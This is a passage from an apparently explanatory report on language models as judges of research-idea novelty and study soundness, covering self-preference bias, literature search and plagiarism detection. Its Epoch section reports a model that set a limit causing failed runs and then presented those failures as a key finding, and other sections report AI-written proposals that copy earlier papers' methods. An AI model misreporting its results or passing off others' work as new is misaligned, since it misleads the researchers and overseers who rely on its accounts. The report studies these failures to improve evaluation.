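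To check this assumption, Sternlicht and colleagues asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing who had written which idea. They chose pairs where the assumption seemed most likely to fail. The sample included all 21 mixed pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, 4 of its mistakes on ideas by GPT-5.4, and 5 pairs it had got right. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the AI-written ideas novel.

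One of the AI-written ideas was a model that learns how events in sound, video and text influence one another over time. The professor called the idea "old" and pointed to a 2019 paper with more than 3,000 citations. The standard prompt includes no related work, so the judge model could have detected the overlap only from what it learned in training.

The check makes it unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6's apparent mistakes were good AI ideas with the wrong label. But it depends on one professor, who spent about ten minutes on each pair and could not be an expert in every area. The professor also knew the field well and may have recognized the generic style of AI-written ideas. The sample included only 5 of the 133 mixed pairs on which the judge had agreed with the label, so it provides little evidence about those pairs.

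The assumption is less secure for stronger idea generators. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the labels far more often when GPT-5.4 had written the AI ideas. The judge may have made more mistakes on these ideas, or some of them may really have been better than the human ones. Four pairs are too few to tell which, and this uncertainty matters because developers are most likely to use a judge on ideas from strong models.

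### Choosing a procedure

Whether to score ideas one at a time or compare them in pairs depends on the decision. Direct comparison avoids bunched scores, and in the human-only test it was also less sensitive to changes in the prompt. But Sternlicht and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when one idea in each pair was AI-written. Comparisons also can't show whether any of the ideas is new enough to test.

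A judge comparing two ideas should see the pair in both orders. If it chooses the first idea each time, it is choosing by position, and the result should count as a tie. Ties can be common. Claude Opus 4.6 tied on 36% of human-only pairs when the prompt simply asked which idea was novel. Anyone publishing an accuracy figure should therefore state how ties were counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on mixed pairs rises from 39.6% to 57.1% if each tie counts as half right instead of wrong.

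Repeated calls reduce random variation. When Sternlicht and colleagues called the judges once for each order of a pair instead of three times, Claude Opus 4.5's ties on the mixed set rose from 18% to 33%. For single ideas, using one call instead of three changed macro-F1 by less than five points, and sometimes improved it. But repetition can't correct an error that the prompt causes, and GPT-5.4's 52.6-point swing occurred even with six calls per pair.

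Reducing the judges' reasoning effort from high to low usually made little difference and sometimes improved their verdicts. Giving them related papers helped only some judges.

The prompt should keep its warnings against trivial combinations. Without them, every judge became less accurate on mixed pairs, perhaps because AI-written ideas often combine known methods. For single ideas, however, removing the warnings raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's macro-F1 on the mixed set by 12.7 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 8.2. A developer who switches judge models therefore has to retest the prompt on ideas from the system that the judge will filter.

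Testing several wordings costs little compared with running experiments. Three verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6 on a single idea cost about five cents, so getting three verdicts for each of four wordings would cost about 20 cents. If the verdict changes with the wording, the system should treat the idea's novelty as unknown and search the literature or ask a person before using computing time on it. Agreement between wordings is weaker evidence, because the model may have missed the same earlier paper every time.

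## Testing whether a model favours its own ideas

In Sternlicht and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed to choose a human idea over one from another copy of itself. That could be self-preference or poor judgment. In other tests, a model's own ideas may be better. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare the model's preferences with those of experts who judge the same ideas.

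### Comparing two gaps

A good test hides who wrote each idea, because a label alone can change a verdict. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labelling a text as the judge's own or someone else's causes bias in both directions. After hiding the labels, the researchers running the test rewrite all the ideas in one style and check that the content has not changed. Each model scores its own ideas and those of other writers, and experts score the same ideas.

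Suppose two ideas get these scores out of 10:

| | Judge model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own idea | 8 | 7 |
| Another writer's idea | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a model scores its own idea 3 points above one it didn't write, while experts score it only 1 point above. The extra 2 points suggest that the model favours its own idea. General leniency can't explain them, because adding the same number of points to every idea doesn't change the difference between two scores. A real test needs many ideas, because expert ratings are noisy, and it must allow for judges that use only a narrow part of the scale.

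These four scores still don't prove that the judge favors its own ideas. If a person wrote the other idea, the judge may prefer AI-written ideas in general. A second model that wrote neither idea can help settle this. If it also puts the first idea 3 points ahead, the two models share a preference, so there is no sign of self-preference. If its gap is 1 point, like the experts', the extra 2 points are specific to the first judge. Replacing the first judge would help only in the second case.

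### The Stanford study

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared AI and human ideas with the help of 104 language-technology researchers. Of these, 49 wrote an idea and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, but removing near-duplicates left only about 200 per topic.

Claude then ranked its own ideas in a five-round tournament. It compared two ideas at a time, and the one it judged better earned a point. Each round paired ideas with similar totals. Si and colleagues had first tried the method on human-written ICLR 2024 submissions, which they converted into proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

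A model rewrote all the ideas in one style before the experts saw them. In a small trial, experts could then tell AI ideas from human ones only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Experts gave Claude's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall scores, 4.85 for Claude's ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, were too close to distinguish. The novelty advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

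Claude probably did not choose the best ideas in its own pool. Si also selected 49 ideas from the pool by hand, and only 17 of them were in Claude's selection. The experts gave Si's selection an overall score of 5.34. Simple self-preference can't explain Claude's weaker choices, because Claude had written every idea in the pool, and favouring them all equally would not change their ranking.

Si and colleagues also tested five AI judging methods on human and AI ideas together. They took the top and bottom quarters by expert rating and checked whether each method put the ideas in the correct half. Claude's pairwise ranking was the most accurate, at 53.3%. A similar test comparing one half of the experts with the other found 56.1% agreement.

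The study had at most 147 ideas and the test used half of them, so the 2.8-point difference amounts to about two ideas. Claude also had an easier target, the average of all the reviewers instead of half of them. The figures therefore show only that both Claude and the experts were close to guessing, not that the experts judged ideas better. They also can't show whether Claude favored its own ideas, because they combine accuracy on human and AI ideas.

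### Judges that prefer AI-written questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested judges on research questions, which specify what to study but not how. Its test, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work that had influenced each paper and proposed five questions of their own.

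The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When they scored each question separately, they rated the best of a model's five questions higher on average than the paper's question in almost every comparison. They preferred the model's questions more strongly when they scored the questions side by side. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the paper's in 49.1% of cases with side-by-side scoring, compared with 27.2% with separate scoring.

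Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing the source of each question. They chose the less obvious one from each pair, as the AI judges did:

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs, and with the AI judges on only 22–40%. Self-preference doesn't explain the disagreement with the judges, because neither judge had written GPT-5.5's questions. A preference for AI prose probably doesn't explain it either, because Gemini had worded the papers' questions.

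Both judges also scored their own questions in the full test, which allows a direct check for self-preference. The percentages below show how often a judge who saw the questions together rated at least one of a model's five as less obvious than the paper's.

| Who wrote the questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro judging | DeepSeek V4 Pro judging |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.7% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 49.5% |
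| GPT-5.5 | 79.3% | 53.3% |

With Gemini as the judge, its questions had a win rate 5.8 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's. Gemini's questions also led by 3.3 points when DeepSeek was the judge, so only 2.5 points could be self-preference. Both judges favored GPT-5.5's questions over their own. The win rates are high partly because each model had five chances to beat a single question, but every model had this same advantage.

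The experts complained that many AI-written questions were narrow and too close to one earlier paper. When asked directly about this, Gemini and DeepSeek judged the paper's question less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the same 50 pairs, respectively. Both models could detect the weakness but didn't seem to count it against a question's novelty.

Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that narrowness also explains the experts' choices, since the judges' verdicts on narrowness matched Expert 1's verdicts on obviousness in 72–76% of pairs. But Expert 1 chose the paper's question so often that the verdicts would match in about 66–71% of pairs even if they were unrelated. The judges' verdicts matched Expert 2's in only 46–50% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

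A revised prompt made Gemini's questions broader, but both experts still preferred the papers' questions, in 62% and 56% of a new set of 50 pairs. Gemini chose its own question in 50% of the pairs and the paper's in 22%, while DeepSeek was almost evenly split. This is not clear evidence of self-preference, because Gemini had also judged GPT-5.5's questions much more favourably than DeepSeek had.

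### People and models planning the same projects

In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had people and models plan the same eight projects. Human experts supplied each project's title, background and goal. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and a researcher in the field then each wrote a one-page plan for it. ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human plans.

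Four physicists and two AI reviewers scored the 32 anonymous plans from 1 to 5 for clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. The AI reviewers were newer than the models that wrote the plans, so this is a test of whether a model favors its own family. The average scores were:

| Who wrote the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
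| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human expert | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The human reviewers gave human and AI plans almost the same average score, but Claude scored the AI plans 0.88 points higher than the human plans, and ChatGPT scored them 0.94 points higher. Neither model clearly favored plans from its own family. Both gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans, which the human reviewers liked least. Claude scored ChatGPT's plans 0.38 points above Claude's, and ChatGPT scored them 0.50 points above. That 0.12-point difference is trivial with only eight plans from each model.

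The AI reviewers may have applied the scoring guide more literally than the human reviewers did. The guide rewards plans that list their tools precisely and discuss risks, and AI plans tend to include long tool lists and a standard step about risk. But neat presentation doesn't explain everything, because the AI reviewers favored AI plans more than the human reviewers did by about 0.9 points for the choice of methods, compared with about 1.1 for clarity.

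The human scores are an imperfect standard. The four human reviewers co-wrote the study and often disagreed, and the result depended on a few projects. The human reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, while the AI reviewers preferred the AI plans in all eight. The study also does not test how well AI judges novelty, because every plan for a project started from the same human idea.

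### Epoch AI's test of newer models

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output from an October 2026 round against the standards Epoch uses for its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding.

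*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees.

Grading of this kind could also help to expose self-preference. If a model preferred its own output to human work that met the standard better, its judgement would be biased. However, it might be favouring AI output in general, as in the physics study, rather than its own output in particular. Having several models judge one another's work would help to distinguish these two biases.

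### Why a model might favor its own ideas

A model may favour its own ideas because it recognizes its own style. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this in 2024 by training models to recognize their own summaries, and found that self-preference rose as recognition improved. In the physics study, both AI reviewers correctly identified all 32 plans as human or AI, while people identified 72% of the human plans and 79% of the AI plans. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, recognized only 67% of the AI plans and favoured them by a smaller margin, 0.52 points. This fits the explanation, but a result from one model is little evidence.

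Asking a reviewer to score the plans before guessing who wrote them did not reduce the gap, but a model may still recognize AI writing unprompted. Changing the text is a better test of whether recognition matters. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026), Mahbub and Feng found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but the preference returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences. Rewriting every idea in one style may therefore leave clues to authorship in the content.

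A second possibility is that models rate familiar text more highly, whoever wrote it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in 2024 that models rated text they could predict easily higher than people did, even when the models had not written it. This could explain why AI reviewers rate the work of other developers' models highly, if models trained on similar data can easily predict one another's writing. The RQ-Bench result is harder to explain this way, because Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's questions to the papers' questions by a wide margin, even though the papers' questions were in Gemini's own words.

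The third possibility is a shared blind spot, where the judge overlooks the same weakness as the writer. The RQ-Bench judges' failure to penalize narrow questions fits this explanation best, because the problem is in the content and affected judges from two developers. But the judges detected the narrowness when prompted about it, so they were able to recognize it but gave it too little weight. Missing knowledge, such as when neither model has learned about an earlier paper, would be harder to fix with a prompt.

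### Using a judge from another developer

Using a judge from another developer can remove a model's bias towards its own output, but that bias was small or absent in both RQ-Bench and the physics study. Judges from other developers still showed the larger bias, a preference for AI-written work in general. DeepSeek preferred GPT-5.5's questions when experts did not, and ChatGPT scored Claude's plans well above human-written plans.

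Models from different developers may also share a base model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found self-preference in all of them. Among models based on Qwen, an openly available family from Alibaba, judges were also biased towards the other model in 9 of 12 pairings with a different model. A developer that wants an independent judge should therefore check which base model the judge uses.

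Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

AI judges don't always favor AI-written work. In Sternlicht and colleagues' set of human and AI ideas, Claude Opus 4.6 approved most of the human ideas and rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The human ideas were exceptionally strong, so the result may not hold when human and AI ideas are closer in quality. A developer can measure the bias of a particular judge and prompt by adding human ideas to the batch, having experts rate a sample of both kinds, and comparing the gap between human and AI ideas in the judge's ratings with the gap in the experts' ratings.

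## Searching for earlier work before calling an idea new

AI systems overrate novelty because they miss earlier work, and the biggest measured problem is finding that work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave two models research proposals that copied published papers. The models recognized about 89% of the copies when given the source paper, but only 51–69% when they had to search for it. Searching doesn't always improve judgments of novelty, because AI judges also misread the papers they find.

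An old idea can pass as new in four ways:

| What goes wrong | What may help |
|---|---|
| The earlier paper appeared after the model's training ended | Searching recent papers |
| The search misses the earlier paper | More queries in different words, and longer lists of results |
| The search finds the paper, but the judge misses the overlap | Comparing the purpose and method of the idea and the paper separately |
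| The model repeats an idea from its training data without recognizing it | Searching even when the model is sure the idea is its own |

All four produce the same verdict, "novel", so a developer can't tell from the verdict which one occurred.

### Experts who went looking for the sources

Most studies ask experts how novel an idea seems. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 language-technology researchers to presume that AI-written research was plagiarized and to look for the source. These experts examined 50 documents, of which 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with Si and colleagues' idea generator, on topics the experts knew well. Four more were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten were papers from a 2024 version of The AI Scientist.

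The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to confirm them. The authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% with the cases where the authors could not be reached included.

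One of Si and colleagues' example proposals used a "resonance graph" to estimate how uncertain a language model is. A 2023 paper had already used the same graph, which it called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the proposal's other steps matched the paper's too. That paper's authors confirmed the match. The experts in Si and colleagues' study had not noticed it, probably because their task was to rate the idea rather than search for its source.

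The experts considered only papers available by April 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended, so all the matching papers were old enough to have been in that data. It's unclear whether the matches came from training, because the idea generator also puts papers in the prompt, and a source could have been among them. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that users can't reliably tell a synthesis from a paraphrase of one source, because they don't know what is in the training data. The same difficulty arises with mathematical results that turn out to be in the literature.

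The 24% figure may be too high, because people who expect plagiarism may see it too readily, and source authors did lower four scores by two points or more. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. They also chose which three of five proposals to assess. Even if the 50 documents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 37%.

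A bigger problem is that Gupta and Pruthi did not have experts search for the sources of human-written proposals, so the study can't show that AI copies more than people do. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may copy more or less. But the proposals whose methods were confirmed to match an earlier paper point by point are still not new, whether the model copied the method or reinvented it.

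Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, tested newer systems that generate ideas in several steps. Six experts gave two of the five systems an average novelty rating of 4.17 out of 5, and gave 2.17 to a system that repeatedly criticized and revised its own draft. The experts rated novelty without a systematic search for sources, which is how Si and colleagues' experts missed the resonance graph, so this is not a replication. Each average comes from only six ratings.

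### How well automatic detectors find a source

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested two models in three conditions:

| Model | Source paper supplied | Model searches for the source | Model relies on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% | 32.7% |

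If the models recognize a source equally well however they get it, these figures imply that the search found it for about 58% of proposals with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. The models also missed 11% of copies even when given the source. GPT-4o may have a better memory score simply because it wrote the copies.

Gupta and Pruthi ran the 36 copies through OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker. Neither tool detected any of them. Turnitin mainly matches wording, and the copies were worded differently from the originals.

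Each copy had a single source, so real AI-written ideas are probably harder to trace. The test also contained only copies, so the figures don't measure how often original ideas are wrongly flagged as copies.

The filter in Si and colleagues' idea generator works much like the search condition. It collects up to 100 papers, picks the ten most similar and compares the proposal with each. It discards only about 1% of proposals, and every document the experts scored 5 had passed this kind of check.

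Newer search methods can do much better when they have more text to work with. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to find the sources of 200 AI-written papers among 100,000 articles. Each paper combined two to four sources. The best system ranked 85% of the sources in its top 10 results and 96% in its top 100. It searched for each sentence separately, which worked better than searching for longer passages. However, a short idea has far fewer sentences to match, and the organizers had favored papers that still contained traceable clues.

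### Inside a literature-based checker

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built the Idea Novelty Checker to improve both the search and the comparison. It works in five steps:

1. A language model turns the idea into search queries, made up of keywords and titles that a related paper might have.
2. The checker collects papers from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. It also uses the whole idea to search for similar passages inside papers, and can add papers related to those that inspired the idea.
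3. It converts the idea and the papers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and keeps the 100 closest papers.
4. A language model re-ranks these papers by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism (how it achieves that purpose), evaluation and field of application. Papers that match on everything come first, and the top ten go forward.
5. A language model compares the idea with the ten titles and abstracts, using 15 expert-labeled examples as a guide. It gives a verdict and names the papers behind it.

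The AI Scientist has a simpler checker, in which a language model writes keyword queries for Semantic Scholar, reads the results and either searches again or decides whether the idea is new. The version that Yamada and colleagues describe also has web access. But a keyword search can miss a paper that uses different terms, as in the "resonance graph" example. Shahid and colleagues cite an evaluation by Beel, Kan and Baumgart in which The AI Scientist judged that micro-batching, a well-established training technique, was novel.

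To see which steps mattered, Shahid and colleagues removed parts of their checker and tested it on 58 ideas that were not novel. The full version rejected 52. The checker rejected 3 with keyword search alone and 6 with embeddings but no re-ranking. When it re-ranked papers by general relevance instead of by purpose and mechanism, it rejected 8, though about eight of its ten papers were the same as the full version's. One or two papers may therefore decide the verdict. But the test included no novel ideas, so it doesn't measure how often the checker would wrongly reject one.

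Shahid and colleagues also compared their final step with other systems' prompts, giving each the same ten papers. Their checker agreed with the experts on 81% of 32 ideas. Si and colleagues' prompt agreed on 78%, one idea fewer, and The AI Scientist's agreed on 47%, partly because it often failed to reach a decision. The experts were two of the paper's authors, who had also labeled the examples in the checker's prompt, so the test favored their system.

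### What a search adds to a judge

Sternlicht and colleagues tested searching on their sets of novel and less novel ideas. In the basic version, a model wrote five queries about each idea's main contributions, and the judge received the best-matching abstract for each query.

The abstracts helped only some judges. On single human-written ideas, they raised macro-F1 by about 6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 but made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.6. On pairs of human and AI ideas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each gained 10.7 points, with ties counted as half right. The other four judges showed no clear change.

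GPT-5.4's overall gain on single ideas in the mixed set was small, although many of its verdicts changed. The published scores imply that the abstracts changed 25 verdicts from wrong to right and 22 from right to wrong, a net gain of three out of 308.

Sternlicht and colleagues read ten of the verdicts that had become wrong once the model saw related abstracts, and found that some overrated novelty and others underrated it. One human idea combined two known ways of comparing probability distributions. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 agreed with the reviewers and called it "a genuinely new synthesis". After reading an abstract on each method, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

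The opposite happened with an AI-written proposal to learn representations of taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first rejected it as "a broad composition of known components". It then read five papers, found that none covered the whole proposal, and called it novel. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because it defined novelty in relation to the papers supplied. A judge following that definition can call an idea novel even when papers it wasn't given already cover it.

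A more thorough search did not solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues let a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run unlimited searches on arXiv, a large preprint site. It scored a macro-F1 of 78 on the mixed set, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. They did not report how GPT-5.6 Sol performs without searching, so the search may have helped that model. All the searches excluded papers from roughly the six months before the conference deadline, to keep the judges from finding the ideas' own preprints. The experiments therefore understate how useful a search is for catching very recent work.

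The specialized checkers did worse than a plain prompt with no search. The table shows results on the mixed set, with approval counts calculated from the published F1 scores. The plain prompt used low reasoning effort and three calls per idea.

| Method | Model | Novel human ideas approved (of 154) | AI-written ideas approved (of 154) | Macro-F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 111 | 1 | 85.4 | $2.59 |
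| The AI Scientist's checker | Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 | 54 | 77.2 | $82.05 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 | 89 | 64.2 | $30.66 |
| Plain prompt | GPT-5.4 | 88 | 3 | 76.6 | $4.77 |
| The AI Scientist's checker | GPT-5.4 | 23 | 0 | 48.1 | $28.41 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | GPT-5.4 | 142 | 117 | 52.6 | $31.10 |

The Idea Novelty Checker classified most of the AI-written ideas as novel with either model. This is probably partly because it counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, or applies known methods in a new field. The plain prompt uses a stricter definition, so the test partly compares definitions of novelty. The AI Scientist's checker was lenient with Claude Opus 4.6 and extremely strict with GPT-5.4.

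These results are consistent with Gupta and Pruthi's. Many of the AI-written ideas in this set were generic, and a judge can reject a generic idea without knowing its exact source. Rejecting a specific, well-disguised copy is much harder without finding the original.

### Adding an idea's own source to the search

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, devised a test that needs no human labels. They scored a published paper's novelty against a pool of earlier papers, added a copy of the paper to the pool and scored it again. The second score should be lower, because the pool now contains the whole idea. They repeated the test with a paraphrase, and with a quarter of the paper's claims reworded and scattered across other papers. The table shows how often the score fell:

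| System | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest paper's embedding | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| AutoResearchClaw's word-matching check | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| NovaScore, which compares individual claims | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| The AI Scientist's judge | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| RAG-Novelty, which rates a paper after a search | 28% | 26% | 24% |

The AI Scientist's judge missed an exact copy 30% of the time, while a simple embedding comparison caught every copy. The judge may do better with a newer model, since Liu and Zhai used GPT-4o mini to obtain its probabilities. They also couldn't remove what the model had learned in training, so its first score may already have been low if it had memorized the paper.

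Agreement with reviewers does not prove that a system is judging novelty. RAG-Novelty's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty on a set of clearly high- and low-rated papers. But when Liu and Zhai replaced its search results with those for another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. RAG-Novelty was apparently judging the paper's general quality from its title and abstract. The correlation disappeared when only accepted papers were included.

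OpenNovelty, which writes an assessment and cites its evidence, did much better in a smaller test on 100 papers. It traced every exact copy, 96–100% of paraphrases, and 76–78% of cases in which Liu and Zhai scattered a paper's claims across several others. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools.

Real earlier work is harder to detect than a planted copy. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered the embedding score in only 25% of cases, because that score depends only on the nearest paper. The named paper typically ranked eighth, so a checker that reads only the top five would often miss it. The pools held only one or two thousand papers, far fewer than a real search has to cover.

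### A checking procedure

These findings suggest a procedure for checking an idea before spending computing time on it. Its steps come from separate experiments, so a developer should test the combination on their own system.

1. Restate the idea's purpose, mechanism and application in standard terms, and replace any invented names with descriptions of what the parts do.
2. Compare the idea with the papers its generator read. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, gave models eight papers at a time and found that one or two of them had the most influence on every part of the idea in 79% of cases. Influence is not copying, but these papers are cheap to check.
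3. Search for each claim separately, using both keywords and embeddings. Include papers published since the model's training ended.
4. Keep at least 20 candidates and rank them by purpose and mechanism.
5. Have a judge compare the idea with each close paper and quote the passages that overlap. Ask separately whether the combination is new, and tell the judge to use its own knowledge as well as the papers.
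6. Get a second verdict without the papers. If the two verdicts differ, ask a person who knows the field.
7. Record a clean result as "no close match found", along with the queries and the date. Repeat the search before starting an expensive experiment.

Developers should also test the checker by adding a copy of the idea, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated paper to the search results. The copy and the paraphrase should lower the novelty score, but the unrelated paper should not. Liu and Zhai found that Si and colleagues' tournament fails this test, because an idea's rank drops by a similar amount whichever kind of paper they add.

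Several signs suggest that a search has failed:

- The results share the idea's vocabulary but not its purpose or mechanism.
- A well-known paper on the topic is missing.
- Each rewording of the query still turns up close papers that earlier searches missed.
- The judge writes that none of the supplied papers covers the idea, but can't name the closest one and explain the difference.
- The checker reaches its search limit without a decision, and the system treats that as approval.
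- The filter rejects almost nothing, like the one that discarded 1% of proposals.

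## Judging whether a planned study is sound and will succeed

Before spending computing time on an idea that has passed a novelty check, the system has to judge whether the planned study is sound and whether the method is likely to work. Language models are bad at approving or rejecting a single plan, but they can often predict which of two methods will score higher on a given test.

### Approving plans before any results exist

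Ho and colleagues' test, SoundnessBench, contains 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments and left out the results. A plan counted as strong if reviewers gave its paper an average soundness score of at least 3 out of 4 (641 plans), and as weak if the average was 2 or less (458 plans).

Twelve models judged the plans. The standard prompt asked each model to explain its reasoning and then rate the plan's rigor as high or low. The strict prompt told it to choose "low" unless there was clear and compelling evidence of rigor. The table shows the share of plans the models approved.

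| Judge | Weak plans, standard prompt | Strong plans, standard prompt | Weak plans, strict prompt | Strong plans, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
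| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The strict prompt greatly reduced false approvals, but models then rejected almost two-thirds of the strong plans on average. The best prompt depended on the model. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model under the standard prompt, but it rejected every plan under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 did better under the strict prompt.

Ho and colleagues also had 12 researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing any results, with one researcher per plan. Under the standard prompt, the average model still approved 64.8% of the plans the researchers judged weak. Under the strict prompt, it approved 15.0% of those plans and 32.5% of the plans they judged strong.

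The published scores also allow a rough comparison between models and people. They imply that the researchers agreed with the reviewers' labels on 260 of the 327 plans, or 80%. By those labels, the researchers approved 58% of the strong plans and 8% of the weak ones, while GPT-5.4, under the standard prompt, approved 56% and 27%, respectively. A single verdict per plan is a noisy measure of human skill, but the gap in approvals of weak plans is large.

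### When one plan in five is sound

More than half of the plans in SoundnessBench are strong, but a system that generates ideas cheaply may produce mostly weak ones. Suppose it writes 1,000 plans, of which 200 are sound, and the judge approves plans at the average rates in the table:

| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved | 0.918 × 200 ≈ 184 | 0.362 × 200 ≈ 72 |
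| Unsound plans approved | 0.740 × 800 = 592 | 0.199 × 800 ≈ 159 |
| Share of approved plans that are sound | 184 ÷ 776 ≈ 24% | 72 ÷ 231 ≈ 31% |

If the system approved all 1,000 plans without reading them, 20% of the approved plans would be sound, so the standard prompt adds very little. The strict prompt cuts the number of experiments by 70%, but most of the plans it approves are still unsound, and it rejects 128 of the 200 sound ones. That could be a reasonable trade if experiments are expensive and the system can easily write more plans, but it is a bad one if good ideas are rare.

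These results use averages over 12 models, and individual models differ. GPT-5.4 would reach about 35% with the standard prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 would reach 37% with the strict prompt and would keep 133 of the sound plans. The researchers' approval rates would give about 64%.

A crude rule that approves any plan above a certain length also does better than the average model under the standard prompt. When Ho and colleagues tested this rule, it approved 63.3% of the strong plans and 41.5% of the weak ones, which would make about 28% of the approved plans sound. They set the cutoff using the labels, which gave the rule some advantage.

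### Why judges approve weak plans

The models can detect a blatant flaw. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures of success in 100 strong plans with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

A model may notice a subtler flaw but give it too little weight. One weak plan proposed training a speech system on both sound and video, then running it on only one of them to save computing. The plan hypothesized that the system would be more efficient but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed this out and approved the plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the planned comparisons might already cover efficiency. Both models seem to have been influenced by the plan's familiar datasets and sensible baselines (the existing methods it would be compared with). The judges in RQ-Bench made a similar mistake when they rated a question highly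 despite recognizing that it was narrow.

Ho and colleagues also tested several other explanations:
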